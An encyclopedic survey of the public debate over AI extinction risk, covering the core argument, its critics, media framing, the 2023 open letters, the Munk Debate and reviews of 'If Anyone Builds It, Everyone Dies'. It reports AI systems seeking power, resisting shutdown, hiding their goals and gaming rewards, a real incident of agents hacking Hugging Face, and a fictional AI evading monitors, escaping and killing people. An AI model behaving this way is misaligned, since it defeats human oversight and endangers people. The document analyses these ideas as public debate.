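# How the public has received warnings about AI risk, and what the critics have changed

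## What the AI-risk arguments say, and who argues about them in public

AI-risk arguments are arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. AI safety is the research and policy field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Philosophers and computer scientists developed the arguments in academic papers and online forums, and since 2014 the arguments have reached general audiences through books, open letters, films and news reports. Critics reply in the same media. Some doubt the predictions, and others think that the warnings serve the companies building AI or draw attention away from the harm AI does now.

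*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways AI might end humanity. People might use it to kill on a vast scale, for instance by getting its help with a biological weapon, or AI systems might pursue goals that clash with human survival. The second worry is more prominent in the literature.

### The argument in four steps

1. AI may come to exceed human abilities.
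2. Its goals are hard to specify and hard to check.
3. A capable system with the wrong goals would resist correction and seek resources.
4. Humans could then lose control for good, or die.

The first step usually involves superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that it might arise from an AI that can improve its own design. Such an AI would get better at improving itself, so each round of gains would speed up the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2026), think the argument may not need superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy could end up in a destructive contest with people.

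Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, is the best-known doubter in this debate. He has argued that enlarging language models, the systems behind chatbots, will not by itself produce human-level AI. Other sceptics deny that intelligence is a single quantity that could keep rising. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such technical obstacles matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years. Marcus's recent objections are largely about timing. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he grants that AI carries many real risks but rejects the idea that humanity might be gone in five years.

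Alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals match human ones, is difficult partly because people leave out whatever they take for granted when they specify a goal. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Engineers have seen smaller versions of this problem. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent (a system that acts on its own towards a goal) that was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to collect keys as well as to open chests with them, and where keys were plentiful it gathered keys and ignored the chests. Checking an AI's goals is no easier than specifying them, because researchers still struggle to interpret what goes on inside large models, and a system with bad goals would have a reason to hide them.

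Some critics think this step is out of date. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Thorstad, a philosopher, informally tested GPT-4o by asking it to imagine itself a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asking whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that current models understand instructions far better than the agent with the bucket did, but weaker evidence about how they will act, since a system can state a rule in conversation and break it during a task. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, in pursuit of a testing goal. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity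 to the AI Risk Conversation* treats the episode as a glimpse of what worries people in the industry.

The third step rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. A system cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, and more resources help with most tasks. The harm does not require malice. In the stock example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns the whole universe, including people, into paperclips.

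Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but disputes what people infer from this. He writes that money would help him with many of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. For the argument to work, AI systems must want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity. He concludes that the leading arguments do not establish a claim this strong, though that does not show the claim is false. A blunter objection is that AI is a tool and people can turn it off. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI. Of these, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that we can always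 switch off an AI that behaves badly.

The arguments also cover how AI might kill people. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts the possibilities by who intends the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* lists the usual scenarios, including engineered disease and nuclear war. It cites researchers at the RAND Corporation, who judged that safeguards in command systems currently prevent AI from causing a nuclear launch, but that this could change if militaries involve AI in launch decisions. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that the extinction arguments are science fiction.

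Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, give a more developed reason for rejecting the last step. Their "normal technology" view is that AI will spread slowly and stay controllable, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes the development of AI products from their adoption by a person or firm, and both from their diffusion through society. They find that diffusion is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. On this account, a capable system gains power only if people give it power, and the people who run hospitals and electrical grids are slow to do that.

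People often compress their opinion of the whole chain into one number, p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues show one way to construct it. They list four things that might save humanity: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough; humanity bans the research; powerful systems turn out to have goals that leave people alive; or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom requires all four to fail, so

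p(doom) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

where each f is the chance that one safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones already have. Someone who puts every f at 50% gets about 6%. With 90% throughout, the result is about 66%, and with 10% it is 0.01%. Disagreements about single steps multiply, which helps to explain why Field can cite one computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, at 99% and another, Yann LeCun, at effectively zero.

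The estimates also cover different outcomes and time spans, so comparing them directly would mean very little. Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead and count a loss of human autonomy as doom. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction alone within a decade at more than 10%.

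### Who makes the case, and who disputes it

AI safety researchers work at nonprofits, government institutes and AI companies. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, gave the standard warning that superintelligence built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. Many of his colleagues come from two older circles, the rationalist community and effective altruism. The rationalist community is the online community around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, and its members first worked out many AI-risk arguments. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, was an early funder of AI safety. Opponents call people in these circles "doomers", a usually pejorative label for anyone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely. In *Will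 AI Kill You?*, Singal complains that some opponents treat the circles' unconventional habits as a rebuttal of their arguments. He donates to effective altruism and admits he may be biased.

Company leaders argue on both sides. According to New Humanist, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei puts the chance of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe at 10–25%, while OpenAI's Sam Altman called superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity's existence in 2015 but has since become more optimistic. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia tells people not to panic. Singal comments that nobody has more reason than Huang to oppose a panic.

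AI ethics is research and advocacy on harms AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation. American Affairs gives the example of models that discriminate against some groups in decisions about jobs, loans and jail time. Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher in the field, sees extinction talk as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather discuss misinformation, biased data and lost privacy. Both rely on the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of AI extinction reduces attention to present harms. This hypothesis doesn't contradict any of the four steps in the AI-risk argument, so a person could accept the whole argument and still believe that publicising it does damage.

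The sceptical scientists, by contrast, mostly dispute steps in the arguments. They include Marcus, Mitchell, Narayanan, Kapoor and LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. TVW quotes LeCun as saying that centralised control of AI is the biggest danger, because AI will mediate what people read and hear.

Investors who oppose regulation form the last group. The venture-capital firm a16z has published a forecast that AI will bring scientific breakthroughs, a golden age for the arts and fewer deaths in war. Peter Thiel warned early that fear would produce harmful overregulation. Opponents of strict rules often also allege regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules for their own benefit. They argue that safety requirements a large company can afford may put its small competitors out of business.

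"Critic", then, covers opponents of the warnings who hold incompatible views of the technology itself. Marcus thinks the industry oversells it. Prakash Narayanan, a techno-optimist commentator (not the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan), expects recursive self-improvement within a year, yet he told Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that the probability of doom by that date is "literally zero". He argues that AI is a multiplayer game in which somebody must pay for every data centre, so no single system can take over.

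They also disagree about what to do. Richard Seymour, writing from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), thinks that talk of extinction wins the companies investment and hides the damage they do. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology. An investor who wants light rules can repeat the charge that the companies are self-serving without sharing any of these concerns. Critics can differ even over a single warning. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* contrasts Marcus, who found one insider's account exaggerated but plausible, with left-leaning critics who dismissed it reflexively.

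The camps also overlap. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent scientists to warn of extinction, also warns about concentrated power, much as LeCun does. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED panel, quotes him on this. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who was on the same panel, complains that people discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, but also fears catastrophic failures if operators put AI into nuclear systems.

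### Framing, agenda setting, salience and three audiences

Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress, and it affects how readers judge the issue. Two local papers can both report accurately on a new cycle lane, one as a story about children's safety and the other as a story about lost parking. Flux (2023) criticised the New York Times's framing of the May 2023 extinction statement, saying its report focused on a hypothetical apocalypse at the expense of AI's role in present-day oppression. Philosophers also use framing. Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity would survive powerful AI instead of how it would die, and they acknowledge that this shifts the burden of proof to the sceptics.

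Agenda setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people consider important. If the evening news leads with burglaries for a month, viewers may start to name crime as the town's main problem, even if burglaries haven't risen. Salience is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues, which is different from what they believe about it. Nearly everyone agrees that they should test their smoke alarm, but they rarely treat it as a priority. So a poll in which most people call AI dangerous doesn't show whether the danger would affect how they vote.

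The general public, elites such as officials and editors, and researchers each want something different from an argument. The public tends to ask what would physically happen. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* describes users who cannot imagine a chatbot killing anyone. A vivid scenario or an alarmed insider may persuade them more than a step-by-step argument.

Officials have limited time and money, so they can find every step of the argument reasonable and still rank a distant, uncertain danger below a nearby one. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers tend to dismiss the concern as speculative. It approves of that for now but insists that protective measures will become necessary as AI approaches human-level generality. Editors need news, so they have more reason to cover a resignation than an argument that has not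 changed since last year.

Researchers want the risk explained as a mechanism, in terms they recognise. Field cites about 100 interviews by Vael Gates, who found that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by their own colleagues to philosophy. Much of the vocabulary of AI safety is unfamiliar to them. In Field's survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract says that 21% had heard of it, which does not match the survey table.) Respondents who knew the concepts least were also the least worried. Field concludes that safety advocates should explain their concepts better, but worried people may read more about the subject, and only about a tenth of those who received the survey answered it. Of the respondents, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about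 them, so some held both views.

Swoboda and colleagues observed in 2025 that criticisms of the AI-risk arguments appeared mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and hardly ever in scholarly form. Researchers who relied on journals therefore had little chance to examine detailed versions of objections that newspaper readers could know well.

### Chronology

- **2014:** Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
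- **2015:** Altman calls superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute's open letter calls for a pause in the most advanced AI work.
- **30 May 2023:** Scientists and executives sign a statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- **February 2025:** Governments at the Paris AI Action Summit turn away from existential risk.
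- **September 2025:** Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face.
- **8–12 September 2026:** Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning, and Amodei calls for slower development, as AP's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recounts.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win control of Congress in midterm elections that Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, links to anger over data centres.

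## How the arguments reached the public, from Superintelligence to the open letters of 2023

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014. The 352-page academic book rests much of its case on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. On this view, a machine could be a brilliant chemist and still have no goal except making paperclips. Many of the rebuttals over the next nine years attacked some form of this claim.

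### 2014: an op-ed, a book and a tweet

The warning reached newspaper readers before *Superintelligence* was published. In early May 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors urged readers of The Independent, in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, not to dismiss superhuman machines as science fiction just because Johnny Depp was starring in a film about one. The headline named only Hawking, but he wrote the article with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

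The four argued that no physical law stops a machine from outthinking humans, and that such a machine could keep improving its own design. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether it can be controlled at all. They compared humanity to people who hear that aliens will land in a few decades and reply that they will leave the lights on. They complained that hardly anyone outside a handful of non-profits was doing serious research on the problem.

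The writers had ties to those non-profits. Tegmark had co-founded one of them, the Future of Life Institute, that March, according to Rose in *When Machines Run Amok*. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the advisory board of another, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the University of Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014). The biographical notes under the op-ed mentioned neither connection. The Humanist's *COSMIC QUEST* credits Tegmark with rallying Hawking and the other two scientists for the op-ed.

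Elon Musk gave the book its widest publicity. On 3 August he recommended it to his Twitter followers and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). ABC News covered the remark the next day and noted that the book would not reach American shops until 1 September (*What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, 2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* acknowledged that such comments were easy to dismiss as melodrama, but cited Musk's prominence as a reason not to.

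Hawking told the BBC later that year that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Bill Gates also voiced concern. By 2017 Rose thought the idea had gained credibility, partly thanks to Tegmark.

Warnings about AI risk were still a small part of the news about AI. In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) sampled 399 articles that five large US newspapers had published between 2009 and September 2018. Business was the main topic of 143 articles, and threats of any kind were the main topic of 34. Journalists tended to be much vaguer about threats to human existence than about lost jobs or privacy. Readers had apparently learned that some famous, clever people were afraid of AI, but not why.

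### The AI researchers reply

Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) pointed out that none of Musk, Hawking and Gates was an AI researcher, which weakened their warnings. Supporters of the warnings soon answered with a list of eminent researchers who did worry, but the best-known specialists to speak up in these years were often sceptics. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He meant that the problem might come one day, but that nobody could usefully work on it yet.

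Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that the dystopian vision confuses intelligence with autonomy. In September 2016 he added data. His article in MIT Technology Review drew on a one-question survey that the field's main American association had sent to 193 of its fellows, people with long records of achievement in AI. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied:

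| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | None |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% (6 fellows) |
| Over 25 years from now | 67.5% (54 fellows) |
| Never | 25% (20 fellows) |

Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that measure, 92.5% of the replies supported his view, and the article ran under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

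Russell, one of the 80, had answered "more than 25 years" and now found his reply counted as evidence that he was not worried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, wrote a response in the same magazine, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the survey covered when superintelligence would come but had no question about whether it would be dangerous. A person can fear something they expect in 40 years, as many people do with climate change. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and he thought the typical expert forecast gave too little weight to late dates.

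This objection is decisive against the headline. Etzioni's numbers are reasonable evidence that few leading researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence soon, but they can't show what those researchers thought about its risks. Dafoe and Russell's claim that the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence "inevitable" is weaker. The fellows could choose only a period or "never", not "perhaps", and 113 of the 193 had not replied. Dafoe and Russell also cited a survey by Bostrom in which more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. That survey did ask about harm, but the figure combines outcomes that are merely bad on balance with existential catastrophe.

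Etzioni replied that November. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he stood by the value of his data. Two years earlier, supporters of safety research had tried to correct the point about timing. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two of them explained that they expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted to start safety research early because it might take decades. They also had to repeat that they did not expect a machine to "wake up" and hate people.

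The exchange resumed in 2019, when Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers on how to keep advanced AI under control. In Scientific American that year, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals want to dominate because evolution favored it, and that machines, which did not evolve, have no reason to want the same. Melanie Mitchell, in the New York Times, found it implausible that a machine could surpass people in general intelligence yet lack the common sense to see what they meant. Neither piece fully answers Bostrom's argument, because instrumental convergence does not require an urge to dominate, and a machine could understand people perfectly and still be indifferent to them. But both raise a fair question for him about why anyone should expect engineers to build such a system.

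### Spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. People could now try a machine that wrote fluent prose, and over the next ten weeks they encountered the arguments about AI risk in four forms.

The Future of Life Institute published the first of the open letters in March 2023. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Musk, Bengio, Russell and Gary Marcus signed it. Munk Debates, advertising its Toronto event in *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), called it a letter by "1000+ scientists", though its best-known signatories included Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

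The letter's questions ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to non-human minds that might replace us, so readers could not tell from a signature which of these fears had moved the signatory. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, a hostile account of that spring, criticizes the institute for asking rhetorical questions and giving no evidence of an unprecedented existential risk. This is a largely fair description of the letter, which at six hundred words had room for a demand and some alarming questions but not for Bostrom's argument. No leading company met the demand for a pause.

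Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an essay for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted a worldwide, indefinite halt to large training runs. He wrote that governments should enforce the halt and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, meaning one in a country that defied an international agreement. Techdirt summarised this as "data centers should be bombed", leaving out the governments and the agreement, and gave the airstrike line in place of the essay's title. But Yudkowsky had also written that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and it was predictable that readers would remember these lines.

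Then, at the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he would be freer to "talk about the dangers of AI", according to Prospect. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and LeCun for the work behind modern AI. He added little to the argument, but sceptics could no longer answer Hawking and Musk by saying that the people who build these systems know better, because Hinton and Bengio were now both worried. They could still cite LeCun, so the public saw two of the three prize-winners worried and the third unconvinced.

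On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, quoted by Field, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

| Document | Length | Demand | Signatories | What coverage stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
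| Pause letter, March | About 600 words | A halt of at least six months to training beyond GPT-4 | More than 1,000 at first, including Musk, Bengio and Russell | Musk, and the pause |
| Yudkowsky's TIME essay, March | A full magazine essay | A worldwide halt with no end date, with military enforcement | Yudkowsky alone | Airstrikes |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May | 22 words | Priority for the risk, with no specific measure | Several hundred, including Hinton, Bengio and Altman | Extinction, and who was warning of it |

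A reporter could print the whole May statement and spend the rest of the article on the signatories, who were the news. Reporters could confirm within minutes that Hinton had signed, but judging whether advanced AI would seek power would have meant reading Bostrom and his critics. The comparison with nuclear war conveyed the scale of the claimed danger without a probability or a mechanism. The New York Times named Musk in its headline on the March letter and "industry leaders" in its headline on the May statement, but gave no reason in either headline to believe the warning.

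Brevity also made the statement easier to sign. Altman, who had not signed the pause letter, could agree that the risk of extinction deserved priority without agreeing to stop anything. A signatory could think the danger remote or near and favour any policy or none. But the public received a conclusion without the arguments for it, so anyone who distrusted the signatories had nothing else to judge it by. It is unclear how much the brevity mattered, because nobody released a long statement with the same names for comparison, and by late May editors were already interested in ChatGPT and Hinton.

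Asterisk's *Why Worry?* lists what the warnings achieved in those months: a cover story in Time, public concern from Hinton and Bengio, a British prime minister who spoke of existential risk, and frightened mothers. It also records the backlash, in which the words "hysteria" and "science fiction" were common. Nature added to the backlash that June with an editorial asking people to stop talking about doomsday while AI was already doing harm.

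### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on the resolution that AI research and development poses an existential threat (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*). Von Wendt (2023), who sided firmly with Bengio and Tegmark and admits to heavy bias, gives a detailed account in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

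Bengio said he had expected superhuman AI to be a long way off until ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. LeCun accepted that such systems were possible, but thought engineers would make them docile, and he rated the danger about as high as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Mitchell thought the danger negligible and called talk of it ungrounded speculation that drew attention from real harms. Von Wendt suggests that the disagreement between LeCun and Mitchell may have helped them, because LeCun came across as the moderate on the stage. He also thinks a debate audience can take in a familiar idea, such as "people have always feared new technology", more easily than an unfamiliar argument about machine goals. One reader replied that LeCun and Mitchell had simply made the better points.

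Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then failed, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. The first result they showed was 61% to 39%, and the final tally was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Munk Debates (2023) also shared an article from The Hub, a Canadian outlet, whose headline led with the crowd's belief that AI poses an existential threat. Both descriptions are accurate, because the resolution lost support but kept its majority.

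According to the article's summary, only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but that does not follow from a net movement of three percentage points. The result would have been the same if 20% had moved towards the sceptics and 17% the other way.

The second vote could have come out at 64% to 36% without anyone changing their mind, for example if 80% of the original sceptics answered the email but only 70% of the others did. Von Wendt did not know how many people had replied. The voters had also bought tickets to hear about AI and extinction, so even an accurate count would have described only one self-selected audience in Toronto. The vote is fair evidence that four well-known scientists failed to shift that audience much in either direction, but it can't show which side had the better arguments or what Canadians thought.

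Even a careful listener could misunderstand a figure. Von Wendt's summary of the debate at first gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10–50%. Bengio wrote in to say that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and that he had got it from a show of hands at a workshop.

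## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and its reviewers

Yudkowsky's 2023 essay for TIME made a drastic demand but had little room for the reasoning behind it. On 16 September 2025, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published that reasoning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for readers with no background in AI. They mean the title literally, and argue that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence in anything like present circumstances, with anything close to current techniques. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI usually known as Zvi, spells out these conditions in *Book Review*. He agrees with the claim but would put "probably" before "dies".

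### The argument and its parables

Yudkowsky and Soares focus on why an AI's goals would differ from the ones its makers intended. They call modern AI systems "grown, not crafted" because engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell what the system's aims are by looking at those numbers.

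The main comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it worked by giving them hunger, lust and a wish for status. Modern people still have those drives but use contraception. In the same way, an AI that engineers reward for pleasing users might acquire a drive that only coincided with pleasing users during training. A more powerful AI could then satisfy that drive in ways nobody wanted.

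In a review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander retells the book's stories about Mink, a chatbot trained to keep people chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and forces them to chat all day. In the next, it prefers artificial partners and kills the human ones. In the third, it finds that strings of nonsense set off its engagement detector better than any conversation, much as opioids set off the human reward system. In the last, it prefers angry partners, for reasons no one could have predicted.

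The evolution comparison is good evidence that training has unpredictable results, but weaker evidence that an AI would end up with no regard for people, because humans still have many of the drives that evolution selected for. Ice cream is still sweet, fatty food, and most parents still love their children. Zvi answers that a near miss is enough, since the best way for a sufficiently powerful system to achieve almost any goal leaves humans out. That may be true, but the history of human evolution doesn't establish it.

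Every chapter opens with a parable. In one, gods compete by designing species, and the ape-god baffles the others by claiming to have nearly won with a creature that has no claws, armour or poison, only a brain. In another, alien birds care intensely about how many stones lie in a nest. The authors think an AI would be as unlikely to care about human happiness as humans are to care whether their houses contain a prime number of stones. In a third, Aztecs confidently await the Spanish, unaware that guns exist. Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, noticed that the sceptics in these tales scoff at a wiser, more alarmed character and then die horribly. The complaint is fair, because although a parable can make an idea easier to grasp, its author decides who turns out to be right and could just as easily write one about a false alarm.

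The middle three chapters tell how an AI called Sable might kill everyone. Its makers run it on an enormous number of chips to solve hard mathematics problems, and it begins to think in a language that their monitoring can't follow. It secretly passes its new aims to the weaker version that the company sells. Escaped copies steal cryptocurrency, recruit human helpers and release an infection that seems like a mild cold but causes cancer a month later. People desperate for cures give Sable more and more computing power until it no longer needs humans.

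Alexander recommends the book but dislikes this story. It depends on an invented technique that makes one AI suddenly much more capable, and whether such a jump will happen is what divides the authors from more moderate colleagues. He also thinks each dramatic twist gives readers another chance to decide the whole thing sounds crazy. In his view, companies would simply hand a real AI control of the economy because it made commercial sense.

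### The demand for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries to sign a treaty to halt AI progress. Inspectors would monitor large collections of the specialised chips used to train AI, and governments would ban research that makes training cheaper. Under the proposed limit, as Collier describes it in *More Was Possible*, nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring, whereas the largest training runs use tens of thousands. The halt would last for decades, during which people might enhance human intelligence and have the enhanced humans work on AI safety.

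Military force would back the treaty. In The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, Soares tells Paul Wood that as a last resort states should bomb data centres even if they belong to a rogue state with nuclear weapons. Alexander sees this as ordinary arms control, in which a threat has to be credible to work, but he wants an account of how to persuade the major powers to agree to the treaty. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asks politicians to signal that they are open to a treaty, and asks everyone else to talk to people, protest and vote.

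### The launch

The launch targeted people who had never followed the debate. *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a page on the book's website, has 23 endorsements, including ones from Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; the actors Stephen Fry and Mark Ruffalo; and several former national-security officials. Fry wrote that he wanted to stand over every political and corporate leader until they had read it.

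The subject had clearly gained much wider attention since 2014, but not everyone who endorsed the book agreed with it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he doubted the current path would lead to extinction. Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, told readers they didn't have to accept the prediction or the remedy. The actor Patton Oswalt thought it was too late to stop AI, which contradicts the book's main demand. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wanted everyone who cares about the future to read the book, yet he told Wood he put the chance of AI killing everyone at "2 percent or higher".

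Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also passed on the authors' request that buyers order early to improve the book's chance of becoming a bestseller. Zvi, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that it came eighth among nonfiction titles on Apple Books and second in the UK, and it appeared on the New York Times bestseller list of 5 October. In the book's Apple Books description, the publisher says that the New Yorker and the Guardian chose it as one of the best books of 2025.

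These lists rank books without giving the number of copies sold. A preorder campaign also concentrates sales in the first week, so a high early rank is better evidence of an organised following than of lasting public interest. It doesn't show that buyers changed their minds, though a survey at a Harvard talk about the book offers some evidence on that question. Most people who discussed the book had probably not read it. Alexander mentions the view that a book is "a ritual object used to power a media blitz", and that the blitz leaves about a paragraph in the public mind.

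### What the reviewers objected to

Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, held that the only question that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct. Several of the most prominent reviewers were more interested in the book's tone and authors. Stephen Marche, who reviewed it alongside *The AI Con* in the New York Times, compared it to a Scientology manual and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares do not define their terms. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Zvi's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, pointed out that they define superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20.

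In her Washington Post review, which the Las Vegas Review-Journal printed in shortened form as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, Grace Byron compared the authors to "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". She thought the book had too many parables and gave vague instructions. She is right that it is vague about what ordinary readers should do, but its proposal for governments is specific, down to counting individual chips.

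*The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins's (2025) New Statesman review, is mostly about Yudkowsky's fan fiction, his acquaintances and his grief for a brother who died at 19. Watkins argued that Yudkowsky was really writing against death, and admitted that he could not say whether AI would one day kill his readers. He also claimed that the authors had dropped Yudkowsky's talk of "nuclear strikes on data centres" to suit a wider audience. Yudkowsky's 2023 essay had proposed airstrikes, not nuclear strikes, and Alexander complained that the book makes its passages on military strikes impossible to miss.

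Arc's reviewer rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's transhumanism, the hope that technology will carry people beyond their biological limits, and noted that the two play it down to build a coalition. The reviewer still thought it would be unwise to dismiss them.

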